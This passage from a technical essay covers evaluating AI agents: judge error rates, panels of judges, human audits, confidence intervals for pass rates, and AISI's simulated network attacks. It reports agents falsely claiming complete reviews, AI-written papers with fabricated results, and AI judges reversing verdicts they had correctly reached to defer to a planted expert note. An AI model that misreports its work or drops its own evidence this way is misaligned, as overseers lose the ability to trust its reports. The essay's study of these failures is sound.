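| Mathematically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Addresses the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |
| Not found in earlier literature | 5 | 2.5% |
| Resolves the whole problem | 2 | 1.0% |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers did not count because they answered the wrong question. Some problem statements contained errors that made the problems too easy, and the agent often misread technical terms that have several accepted meanings.

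If a task required four such results and the answers were independent, its pass rate q would be about 1% if each result only had to be mathematically correct. If each result also had to address the intended question and be new, q would be about 1 in 2.6 million. The stricter definition divides p, the success rate for a single result, by 12.6 and q by about 25,000.

### Results that are already known

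Feng and colleagues spent longer searching the literature than checking the mathematics. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts looked further. They think it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining five but never published them. Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper.

AI systems have since done more on such problems than these results show. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) agrees that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques, but it names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. It also applies an all-or-nothing rule, since it still lists a problem as open after two of its three parts have been settled. The last row of the table applies that rule to Aletheia's answers, three of which solved only part of a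 problem.

A known result counts as a failure only if the task asks for a new one. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke report finding published solutions to ten problems that the Erdős Problems website had not marked as solved. This was useful because mathematicians had been working on problems that someone had already solved. The same ten solutions would have failed a task that required new proofs.

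Sometimes a strict judge must reject a result because the task itself is flawed. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, re-reviewed its earlier version and removed a problem whose answer was already in the literature. An agent that found that answer would have solved the problem as set, but a judge looking for novelty would have had to reject it.

### Unsupported claims

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents said they had done with the logs of what they did. Twelve models reviewed collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The test counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

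By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not disclose the gap. Together these are 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

The agents read every file in 366 runs, so at least 409 of their 775 claims of a complete review (53%) were false. A program measured which files the agents had read, but a language model classified their final reports, so the 67.9% is more reliable than the figures for misleading reports.

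Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. An agent could in principle find every important defect without opening every file, but a judge that sees only the final report can't tell which agents read everything and which falsely claimed to.

Distinguishing false claims from unsupported ones can matter more than the judge's accuracy. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check 6,978 numerical results and figure labels in 144 papers written by AI systems. For each claim, the agent read the paper's code and ran it where necessary. It verified 50.0% of the claims and found that 21.2% conflicted with the data, code or results. It could not check the other 28.8% because the code was missing or inconclusive.

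Of the claims in 27 papers accepted at a conference for AI-written research, 19.8% were verified, 11.7% were contradicted and 68.5% could not be checked. A judge that accepts uncheckable claims would therefore pass 88.3% of the claims, while one that accepts only verified claims would pass 19.8%. The chance that four independent claims all pass would be 61% under the first policy and 0.15% under the second.

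The errors were concentrated in some papers. At least one claim was contradicted in 59.3% of these papers, but with about 90 claims per paper and an error rate of 11.7%, independent errors would have affected nearly every paper.

### Duplicates

Duplicate finds lower the pass rate even when every claim is true, as they do with pooled attempts. If each valid attempt finds one of ten bugs at random, the probability that four valid claims are all different is (10 × 9 × 8 × 7)/10^4, or 50.4%. Without retries, this lowers the pass rate of the four-result task from 6.25% to 3.15%.

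*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) merges claims with the same meaning before counting them. In its 40 tasks, an agent receives scientific data and decides for itself what the data support. Four coding agents built on the same model made about 3.7 to 4.3 distinct claims per task. The best two claims earned only about 44 of 80 points for evidence, and agents got almost no credit for testing a claim on other data. These are scores rather than acceptances, so they don't give a pass rate, but evidently a claim could be distinct without being well supported.

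Deciding what counts as a duplicate takes judgement. Two inputs may crash a program at different lines because of the same faulty function. In mathematics, one result may be a special case of another, and *OpenFrontiers* reviewers rejected some candidate problems for that reason.

When a judge checks whether N claimed results are distinct, the chance of a mistake grows quickly with N because the judge has to compare every pair. Four claims make 6 pairs, ten make 45, and twenty make 190. If the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly merging each pair, independently, it keeps four distinct results separate 88.6% of the time, ten 40.3% of the time, and twenty 2.2% of the time.

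### A judge with known error rates

The judge's mistakes can be summarised by two numbers. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of invalid sub-results that it accepts. The *false rejection rate*, r, is the share of valid sub-results that it rejects. A sub-result is valid with probability p, so the judge accepts it with probability

a = (1 − r)p + f(1 − p)

If the judge's errors are also independent from one sub-result to the next, a takes the place of p in the product rule, and the task passes with probability a^N. Some of these passes include invalid results. The share in which all N sub-results are valid is

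((1 − r)p/a)^N

For the four-result task, a lenient and a strict judge compare as follows.

| Judge | f | r | Pass rate | Passes with four valid results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 6.25% | 100% |
| Lenient | 0.2 | 0 | 13.0% | 48% |
| Strict | 0.02 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 92% |

The lenient judge doubles the pass rate, but more than half of the runs it passes contain at least one invalid bug. The strict judge is more accurate, but it fails 34% of the runs in which the agent found four valid bugs.

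The lenient judge is more accurate for a stronger agent on a longer task. With 20 sub-results and p = 0.95, the true pass rate is 35.8%, compared with 44.2% under the lenient judge and 4.5% under the strict one. Nearly all the sub-results are valid, so a judge has many more chances to reject a valid one than to accept an invalid one.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so a correct pass rate does not show that the individual verdicts are correct. A judge with f = r = 0.1 reports the correct pass rate of 6.25% for the four-result task, but 34% of its passes include an invalid result.

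A false acceptance rate of 0.2 is realistic for difficult work. Aletheia's checker passed at least 137 of at most 625 clearly wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate was at least 21.9% if it judged one answer per problem.

### Panels of judges

An evaluator worried about false passes might use three judges and let any of them veto a result. If each judge independently rejects 5% of valid results, all three accept a valid result 85.7% of the time (0.95^3). On a task that needs four successes, they accept all four valid results 54.0% of the time (0.95^12), so an agent that never makes a mistake would fail almost half of its runs.

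The next table assumes that each judge also accepts 20% of invalid results. The first column of percentages is for an agent whose results are always valid, and the other two are for p = 0.5.

| Rule | Pass rate, p = 1 | Pass rate, p = 0.5 | Passes with four valid results, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 81.5% | 10.9% | 47% |
| Majority of three | 97.1% | 9.0% | 67% |
| Any of three can veto | 54.0% | 3.5% | 96% |

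A veto gives the most trustworthy passes, while a majority vote reduces both false passes and false rejections. Both effects depend on the judges making different mistakes. If all three judges would reject the same 5% of valid results, a veto and a majority vote would each reject that same 5%, as a single judge would.

Asking the same model to judge a run three times may add little over asking it once. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took a majority vote over three verdicts from one model on each of 400 customer-service runs and found no measurable gain over a single verdict.

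### Correcting for the judge's errors

If f and r are known, an evaluator can solve the equation for a to recover p:

p = (a − f)/(1 − r − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when a diagnostic test makes mistakes. If the lenient judge accepts 60% of sub-results, then p is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5. An evaluator who has only the binary rewards can first take the Nth root of the pass rate. For N = 4 and a pass rate of 13.0%, the root is 0.6, which gives the same p and a corrected pass rate of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. This method also requires the sub-results to be independent and equally difficult.

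The correction makes the estimate less precise, because any random error in a gets divided by 1 − r − f. To estimate p as precisely as with a perfect judge, the evaluator needs more attempts by a factor of

a(1 − a)/(p(1 − p)(1 − r − f)²)

At p = 0.5, the factor is 1.5 for the lenient judge and about 1.3 for the strict one. For a judge with f = r = 0.3, it is 6.25. If f and r add up to 1, the judge accepts valid and invalid results at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about p, however many are collected.

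With few attempts, the formula can give an impossible estimate of p, such as −0.06 when the lenient judge accepts 3 of 20 results. This may be chance, or f may be lower on this task than the evaluator believed. The error rates have to be measured on similar work, since a judge that is reliable on short bug reports may not be reliable on long proofs.

When a task has many parts, a small error in the estimate of a judge's false rejection rate greatly changes how many correct runs are expected to fail. One of Mohammadi's judges flagged none of 100 correct runs, which is still compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, a judge that checked each part of a 20-part task would fail 52% of perfect runs.

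### Expert referees

People usually judge research-level work, and even they need a rule for borderline cases. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

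*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) ran four systems on ten problems and recruited 30 expert referees. At least two referees graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone checking the correction.

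Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. The best single system passed six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. On two other problems, systems produced solutions that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. If the task had required all ten proofs, every system would have scored 0.

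The referees often found that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. Some cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them. A judge that checked a few steps at random could easily miss such a gap, because most steps would be sound.

The rules also guaranteed a correct, comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Three systems solved one problem by adapting its contributor's published proof of a related result, and several solutions to that problem reused his wording and labels without citing him. A judge that required original work might have rejected these solutions.

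In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write full research papers on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

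The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, none of which recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Both verdicts therefore look sound, although two papers are far too few to estimate a rejection rate.

Blind review is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. At that rate, assuming independent decisions, four accepted papers would all be accepted again only about 6% of the time.

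### False rejections by AI judges

A judge can reject many runs without being good at finding errors. Mohammadi tested this with a simulated customer-service desk, where a program generated 100 correct runs and 300 runs with exactly one fault each. Because he had planted the faults, he knew the right verdict for every run.

The table gives the error rates for four judges. The last column applies the false rejection rate to four valid results in a row.

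| Judge | Correct runs rejected (r) | Faulty runs accepted (f) | Chance of accepting four valid results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and reply | 33% | 38.7% | 20% |
| Same model, told to check each step | 0% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Same model, majority of three step-by-step checks | 1% | 15.7% | 96% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check each step | 100% | 1.0% | 0% |

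The smallest model caught 99% of the faults but also rejected every correct run. These are small models, and larger ones may do better, but an evaluator who tests any judge only on bad work cannot tell whether it also rejects correct work.

The judge that saw only the reply had the same problem, though less obviously. It rejected between 34% and 76% of runs with certain faults, such as a refund issued without the required check. But these faults did not change the reply, so the judge could not have detected them, and it rejected the matching correct runs just as often.

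Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rejection rate on matching correct runs from the rejection rate on faulty ones. In the notation used here, the difference is (1 − f) − r. The correction for p divides by this difference, so if it is near zero, the judge's verdicts can't be corrected to give a usable estimate of p.

### Judges that follow an earlier verdict

An AI judge that investigates properly may still fail to rely on what it finds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the full log of an agent's work and tools to inspect the result. They then added one sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found that it failed or that it succeeded, whichever contradicted the judge's original verdict.

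Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%. Notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success on every set except one, which consisted of software tasks with executable tests.

In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models gathered the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the supposed expert. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still failed the run.

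A note that asserted a particular error influenced the judge much more than one that asked it to check for that error. An evaluator using an adversarial judge can therefore ask it to search for faults without implying that someone has already found one. Brown and colleagues didn't test a general instruction to be sceptical, so it is still unknown how many false rejections that causes.

They did test four safeguards with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note sometimes corrected a verdict that had been wrong, so they measured both effects.

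| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence required for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of rejections that cite no observed failure | 16% | 29% |

If the judge wrongly rejected valid sub-results at the rates in the middle column, an agent with four valid sub-results would pass 45% of the time without a safeguard and 81% of the time with the best one. The best safeguard was a single sentence, but it removed more than half of the useful corrections. Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of misleading note the judge would see, so it would probably work less well against other influences.

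### Evidence for rejections

Requiring evidence for a rejection protected valid work less than expected, with only a small improvement from 18% to 16%. This may be because a judge determined to agree with a note can usually find something to cite.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can reject a result only on conclusive evidence that others can reproduce, such as an input that makes a program fail. If the system can't complete a necessary check, it withholds full verification instead of calling the result wrong.

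The test used 36 programming and command-line tasks with five runs each, some passing and some failing. The system ranked a passing run first, or tied for first, on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model to score the logs. On two of the other six tasks, the system rejected the only passing run because it read one clause of the instructions too literally, so its evidence was solid but addressed the wrong requirement.

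The system also found that the benchmark's own tests had accepted one agent's incorrect code. The task asked for fast code to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and the tests checked only one matrix of each size. The system found a two-by-two matrix for which the code returned a wrong eigenvector. A fixed test program is consistent, but its false acceptance rate depends on how many cases it covers.

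### Human audits

The most direct way to measure f and r is to have people check a random sample of both the judge's acceptances and its rejections. Suppose the strict judge from earlier accepts 460 of 1,000 claims and rejects 540. An auditor checks 100 from each group and finds about 2 invalid claims among the accepted and about 9 valid claims among the rejected.

Scaling these up gives about 10 invalid claims among all accepted claims and about 50 valid claims among all rejected ones. The number of valid claims is therefore about 460 − 10 + 50 = 500. The judge wrongly rejected 50 of those 500, so r is about 10%, and it wrongly accepted 10 of the 500 invalid claims, so f is about 2%.

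Auditing only rejections leaves f unknown. For *FABSCORE*, six researchers reviewed the fabrications that a checking agent reported in 30 papers. They confirmed 142 of 144 reports (98.6%) when the agent was Anthropic's Claude Code and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when it was OpenAI's Codex. The team chose Claude Code for the full study because it made fewer false reports.

But Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same 30 papers. If the two agents counted claims the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 of them, or 47%. In that case, the 21.2% fabrication rate in the full study is probably too low, and some of the claims the agent verified may be false.

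The researchers could also see each verdict and the agent's explanation while they checked it, which may have inclined them to agree. They still rejected a fifth of Codex's reports, so they did not always defer to the agent. An auditor who judges each claim before seeing the verdict would remove this possible bias. A reviewer who tries to fool the judge, as one did with Wan and colleagues' grader, can find weaknesses that a random sample would miss.

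## What a handful of runs says about p

Even with a perfect judge, an evaluator has only a list of passes and failures, and the list is short when tasks are expensive. If an agent passes three runs out of ten, its pass rate, q, may be 30%, but an agent with a q of 15% would also pass exactly three out of ten 13% of the time, and one with a q of 50% would do so 12% of the time. An interval shows which values of q remain plausible, but few evaluators report one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

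### The binomial model

Assume that runs are independent and that each passes with probability q. The probability of x passes in n runs then has the same form as it did for pooled attempts:

C(n, x) × q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x)

The number of passes in a set of runs follows a binomial distribution. For the four-result task, where q is 6.25%, ten runs contain no passes 52.4% of the time, one pass 35.0% of the time, two 10.5% of the time and more than two 2.1% of the time. The number of successful attempts follows the same distribution, with p in place of q.

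### Why the textbook interval fails

Over many sets of n runs, the observed pass rate x/n varies around q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). Since q is unknown, the textbook method puts x/n in its place. The result is called the standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate:

x/n ± 1.96 × √((x/n)(1 − x/n)/n)

The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the observed rate follows approximately when n is large. For 3 passes in 10 runs, the interval is 1.6% to 58.4%, which looks reasonable. But for 1 in 5, it starts at −15%. For 0 in 10, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though ten failures don't prove that the agent can never pass.

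On hard tasks, the textbook interval often has zero width because no run passes. If many evaluators each ran the four-result task ten times, more than half would see no passes and report such an interval. The textbook interval contains the true pass rate of 6.25% only when there are one, two or three passes, so its actual coverage is 47% instead of the intended 95%.

The bootstrap, another popular method, has the same flaw. It draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. If all ten runs failed, every new sample contains only failures, so the averages don't vary.

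### Three intervals for small samples

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the value of q at which the observed number of passes or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the value at which the observed number or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 0 in 10, the upper limit solves (1 − q)^10 = 0.025, which gives

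q = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 30.8%

The lower limit is 0 because ten failures are consistent with a q of 0. For three passes in ten runs, the limits are 6.7% and 65.2%. An agent with a q of 6.7% would pass three or more of the ten runs 2.5% of the time, and one with a q of 65.2% would pass three or fewer 2.5% of the time.

Statistical software computes the limits from the beta distribution introduced earlier. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution, and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution.

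This method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every value of q. The interval misses the true q only if the number of passes is so high or so low that a result at least that extreme has a probability below 2.5%. Each of these two errors therefore happens less than 2.5% of the time. Because the number of passes is a whole number, their probabilities usually add up to well under 5%, which makes the interval wider than it needs to be.

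The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from q instead of x/n. It contains every q that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate:

(x/n − q)² ≤ 1.96² × q(1 − q)/n

For 0 in 10, dividing both sides by q gives q ≤ 0.384 × (1 − q), so the upper limit is 0.384/1.384, or 27.8%. In general, solving the quadratic equation gives limits of

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96))/(n + 3.84)

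The centre of the interval is the pass rate after adding 1.92 passes and 1.92 failures to the data, which pulls it towards 50%. For 3 passes in 10 runs, the centre is 35.6% and the limits are 10.8% and 60.3%. Coverage is close to 95% on average over many values of q, but lower for some.

The *Bayesian interval* starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each value of q was before the runs. The uniform prior, a common choice, treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data, q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x), and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution. The interval leaves out 2.5% of this distribution at each end. For 0 in 10, the chance that q exceeds v is (1 − v)^11, so the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/11), or 28.5%.

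Anyone who accepts the prior can say that q has a 95% chance of being in this interval, which neither of the other methods allows. But the interval depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, lowers the upper limit for 0 in 10 to 21.7%.

The table gives 95% intervals for q.

| Passes | Textbook | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
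| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 70.8% | 0% to 56.1% | 0.6% to 60.2% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 52.2% | 0% to 43.4% | 0.4% to 45.9% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 27.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| 1 of 5 | −15.1% to 55.1% | 0.5% to 71.6% | 3.6% to 62.4% | 4.3% to 64.1% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 26.2% to 87.8% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 30.8% to 83.3% |
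| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 71.5% to 99.8% |

Among methods other than the textbook one, the choice matters less than the number of runs. After ten failures, their three upper limits differ by about three percentage points, but each is at least 15 points lower than it was after five.

An evaluator who only wants an upper limit can put the full 5% chance of error on that side. For 0 in 10, this lowers the Clopper-Pearson limit from 30.8% to 25.9%. The 14.6% that Wan and colleagues give for 0 in 19 is also a one-sided limit, and the two-sided method gives 17.6%.

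### How often the intervals are right

Simulations can test these methods because the true pass rate is known. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap also did badly. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every size.

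Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two and consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative. However, their main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees 95% coverage on average. When they tried other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this soon went away with more data.

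Arawjo tested more methods for evalstats, a software package that chooses a statistical method automatically. The pass/fail simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
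| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

The textbook interval is least reliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. With a true rate of 2%, 74% of samples of 15 runs contain no passes, and each of those gives an interval of zero width.

Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval, although the paper says that its methods should be slightly conservative, and only Clopper-Pearson kept 95% coverage in the worst case. For comparisons between two models, Arawjo rejects the method with the best overall score because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case. Applying the same concern to single pass rates would strengthen the case for Clopper-Pearson, although its intervals are about 10% wider.

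That case is strongest for tasks that need several successes, because their pass rates are often close to zero. If a task has eight sub-results and p is 0.6, q is 1.7%. With ten runs, the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals contain the true q only if no run passes, because a single pass puts their lower limits above 1.7%. They therefore contain it 84% of the time, while the Clopper-Pearson interval contains it 99% of the time. Arawjo simulated no pass rate below 2%, and only about one in fifty of the rates in Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation is that low.

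The Wilson interval is a good default for an average benchmark score. Clopper-Pearson is safer for claiming that a pass rate lies below some limit, which is usually what an evaluator wants to do after seeing few or no passes. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

All of these intervals assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success, so they suit repeated runs of one task but not 50 trials pooled from five runs of each of ten tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar case with groups of related questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

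### From q to p

If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, p is the Nth root of q, so taking the Nth root of both limits of an interval for q gives an interval for p. Because p increases with q, the interval for p contains the true p exactly when the interval for q contains the true q, so the two intervals have the same coverage.

On the four-result task, 3 passes in 10 runs give a Clopper-Pearson interval for q of 6.7% to 65.2%. Taking fourth roots gives an interval for p of 0.51 to 0.90. Even 10 failures in 10 runs would allow a p of up to about 0.75, so they wouldn't rule out an agent that gets 70% of sub-results right.

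| Passes | p for N = 4 | p for N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.94 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.51 to 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.91 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 |

For longer tasks, passes constrain p more tightly, but failures provide even less information about it. On a task with 20 parts, an agent that gets each part right 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of failing ten runs in a row.

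The root of the observed pass rate is a poor point estimate of p, which is a good reason to report the interval instead. On the four-result task with a true p of 0.5, ten runs give an estimate of 0 more than half the time, and the average estimate is 0.28.

Bayesian intervals need extra care here because a prior that is neutral about q isn't neutral about p. If the evaluator treats all values of q as equally likely on the four-result task, she assumes a 50% chance, before any runs, that p is above 0.84. Ten failures then give an upper limit for p of 0.73. If she instead treats all values of p as equally likely, the limit is about 0.62. Either prior could be described as neutral, so she should state which one she used.

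If the steps are not independent, then by the multiplication rule the Nth root of q is the geometric mean of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. This mean may be far from the share of attempts that succeed. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, each attempt succeeded half of the time, but q was 18.6%, and its fourth root is 0.66.

### From p to q

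An evaluator who can score each attempt can also estimate p first and calculate q from it. Suppose ten runs of the four-result task contain 40 attempts, 30 of which gave valid results. The Clopper-Pearson interval for p is 0.59 to 0.87. Raising both limits to the fourth power puts q between 12% and 58%, with a central estimate of 0.75^4, or 32%. Scoring only whole runs, with three passes in the same ten, would have put q between 6.7% and 65.2%.

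Scoring individual attempts helps more when few runs pass. The two agents in the introduction both scored 0 of 10, though one had a p of 0.5 and the other could not find any bugs. Based on the rewards, both have the same interval for q, 0 to 30.8%. If the first agent produced 20 valid results in 40 attempts, its interval is 0.34 to 0.66 for p and 1.3% to 19.2% for q. If the second produced none in 40 attempts, its interval is 0 to 0.09 for p and 0 to 0.006% for q.

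This method relies on independence twice, once to treat the 40 attempts as separate trials and once to calculate q as p^4. If attempts in the same run have a correlation of 0.3, the 40 carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, so the interval for p should be wider. The true q would also be higher than p^4. The ten rewards give a wider interval for q, but that interval stays valid when the attempts within a run are related.

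### A 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs simulated cyberattacks that are all-or-nothing in this sense. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. It would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

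A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished in 6 of 10 runs, and AISI described its results as stronger. AISI did not publish confidence intervals for these counts. The shaded bands on its charts show the fewest and most steps completed in any run. Such a range tends to widen with more runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

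The Clopper-Pearson intervals are 6.7% to 65.2% for the earlier checkpoint and 26.2% to 87.8% for the later one. They overlap a lot, but overlap is not a proper test of a difference. Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. If both checkpoints had the same pass rate, the nine passes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 runs, which gives 167,960 possible arrangements. The earlier checkpoint gets three passes or fewer in 31,060 of these and six or more in another 31,060. A gap of at least three passes in either direction would therefore occur by chance 37% of the time, which is a p-value of 0.37.

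Samples this small could easily miss a large improvement, so this result is not evidence that the checkpoints are equally good. Given 3 passes in 10 for the earlier checkpoint, the later one would have needed 9 in 10 to bring the p-value below 0.05. The hybrid score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues mention, combines the two Wilson intervals and puts the difference in pass rates between −12 and +60 percentage points.

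In a Bayesian comparison with a uniform prior for each pass rate, the later checkpoint has a 90% chance of being better. Fisher's test corresponds to a prior weighted as heavily as possible against the observed difference, which lowers the chance to 82%. These figures sound more favourable than the p-value of 0.37 but are consistent with it, because the p-value measures how often equal checkpoints would produce a gap this large, not how likely they are to be equal.

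Other results support an improvement. The later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier one never had. If the earlier one also had ten runs, an exact test that combines the two simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. The difference is probably real, but the runs don't show how large it is.

One run can change how a result looks. AISI's May post reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint. The Decoder had reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 from AISI's previous tests. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 2 of 10 is 2.5% to 55.6%, so the change from 20% to 30% is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

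### What the network attack says about single steps

The 32nd root of the pass rate is 0.963 (interval 0.919 to 0.987) for the earlier checkpoint and 0.984 (interval 0.959 to 0.996) for the later one. These figures depend on how a task is divided into steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) says Cooling Tower, the second simulation, has seven steps, so the same 3 of 10 there implies an average success rate of only 0.84 per step.

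A constant success rate per step also fits The Last Ones poorly. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Its three successful runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. If every step had a success rate of 0.963, unsuccessful runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The failures therefore seem to have been concentrated in the later part of the attack, although seven runs are weak evidence for this.

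Some of these runs may have failed because they ran out of tokens rather than because the model got stuck at a particular step. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens and found that the model was still making progress as it approached the limit. The pass rate therefore depends on the token budget as well as the model, and a larger budget might have turned some failures into passes.

### When a few runs are enough

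Later in 2026, AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that, unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route into the network, so the pass rates are not directly comparable. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

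A few runs are enough to answer the main question here, which is whether the models' pass rates differ. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had only three runs, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.002 for 0 of 3 passes against 12 of 12. There is much more uncertainty about how reliable the newer models are. Twelve passes in 12 runs give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 73.5% to 100%, so GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail one run in four.

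For GPT-6 Astra, the interval also depends on how an evaluator treats a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. Leaving it out gives 71.5% to 100%, and counting it as a failure gives 61.5% to 99.8%. Leaving it out seems right, because Mathur describes the fault as unrelated to the test. If runs were more likely to crash when the model was doing poorly, leaving out the crashed runs would make the pass rate look too high.

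These intervals apply only to the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. No security team was responding to attacks, either. More runs under the same conditions would narrow the intervals, but they would not show how often the models succeed when the router is configured correctly or when defenders respond.

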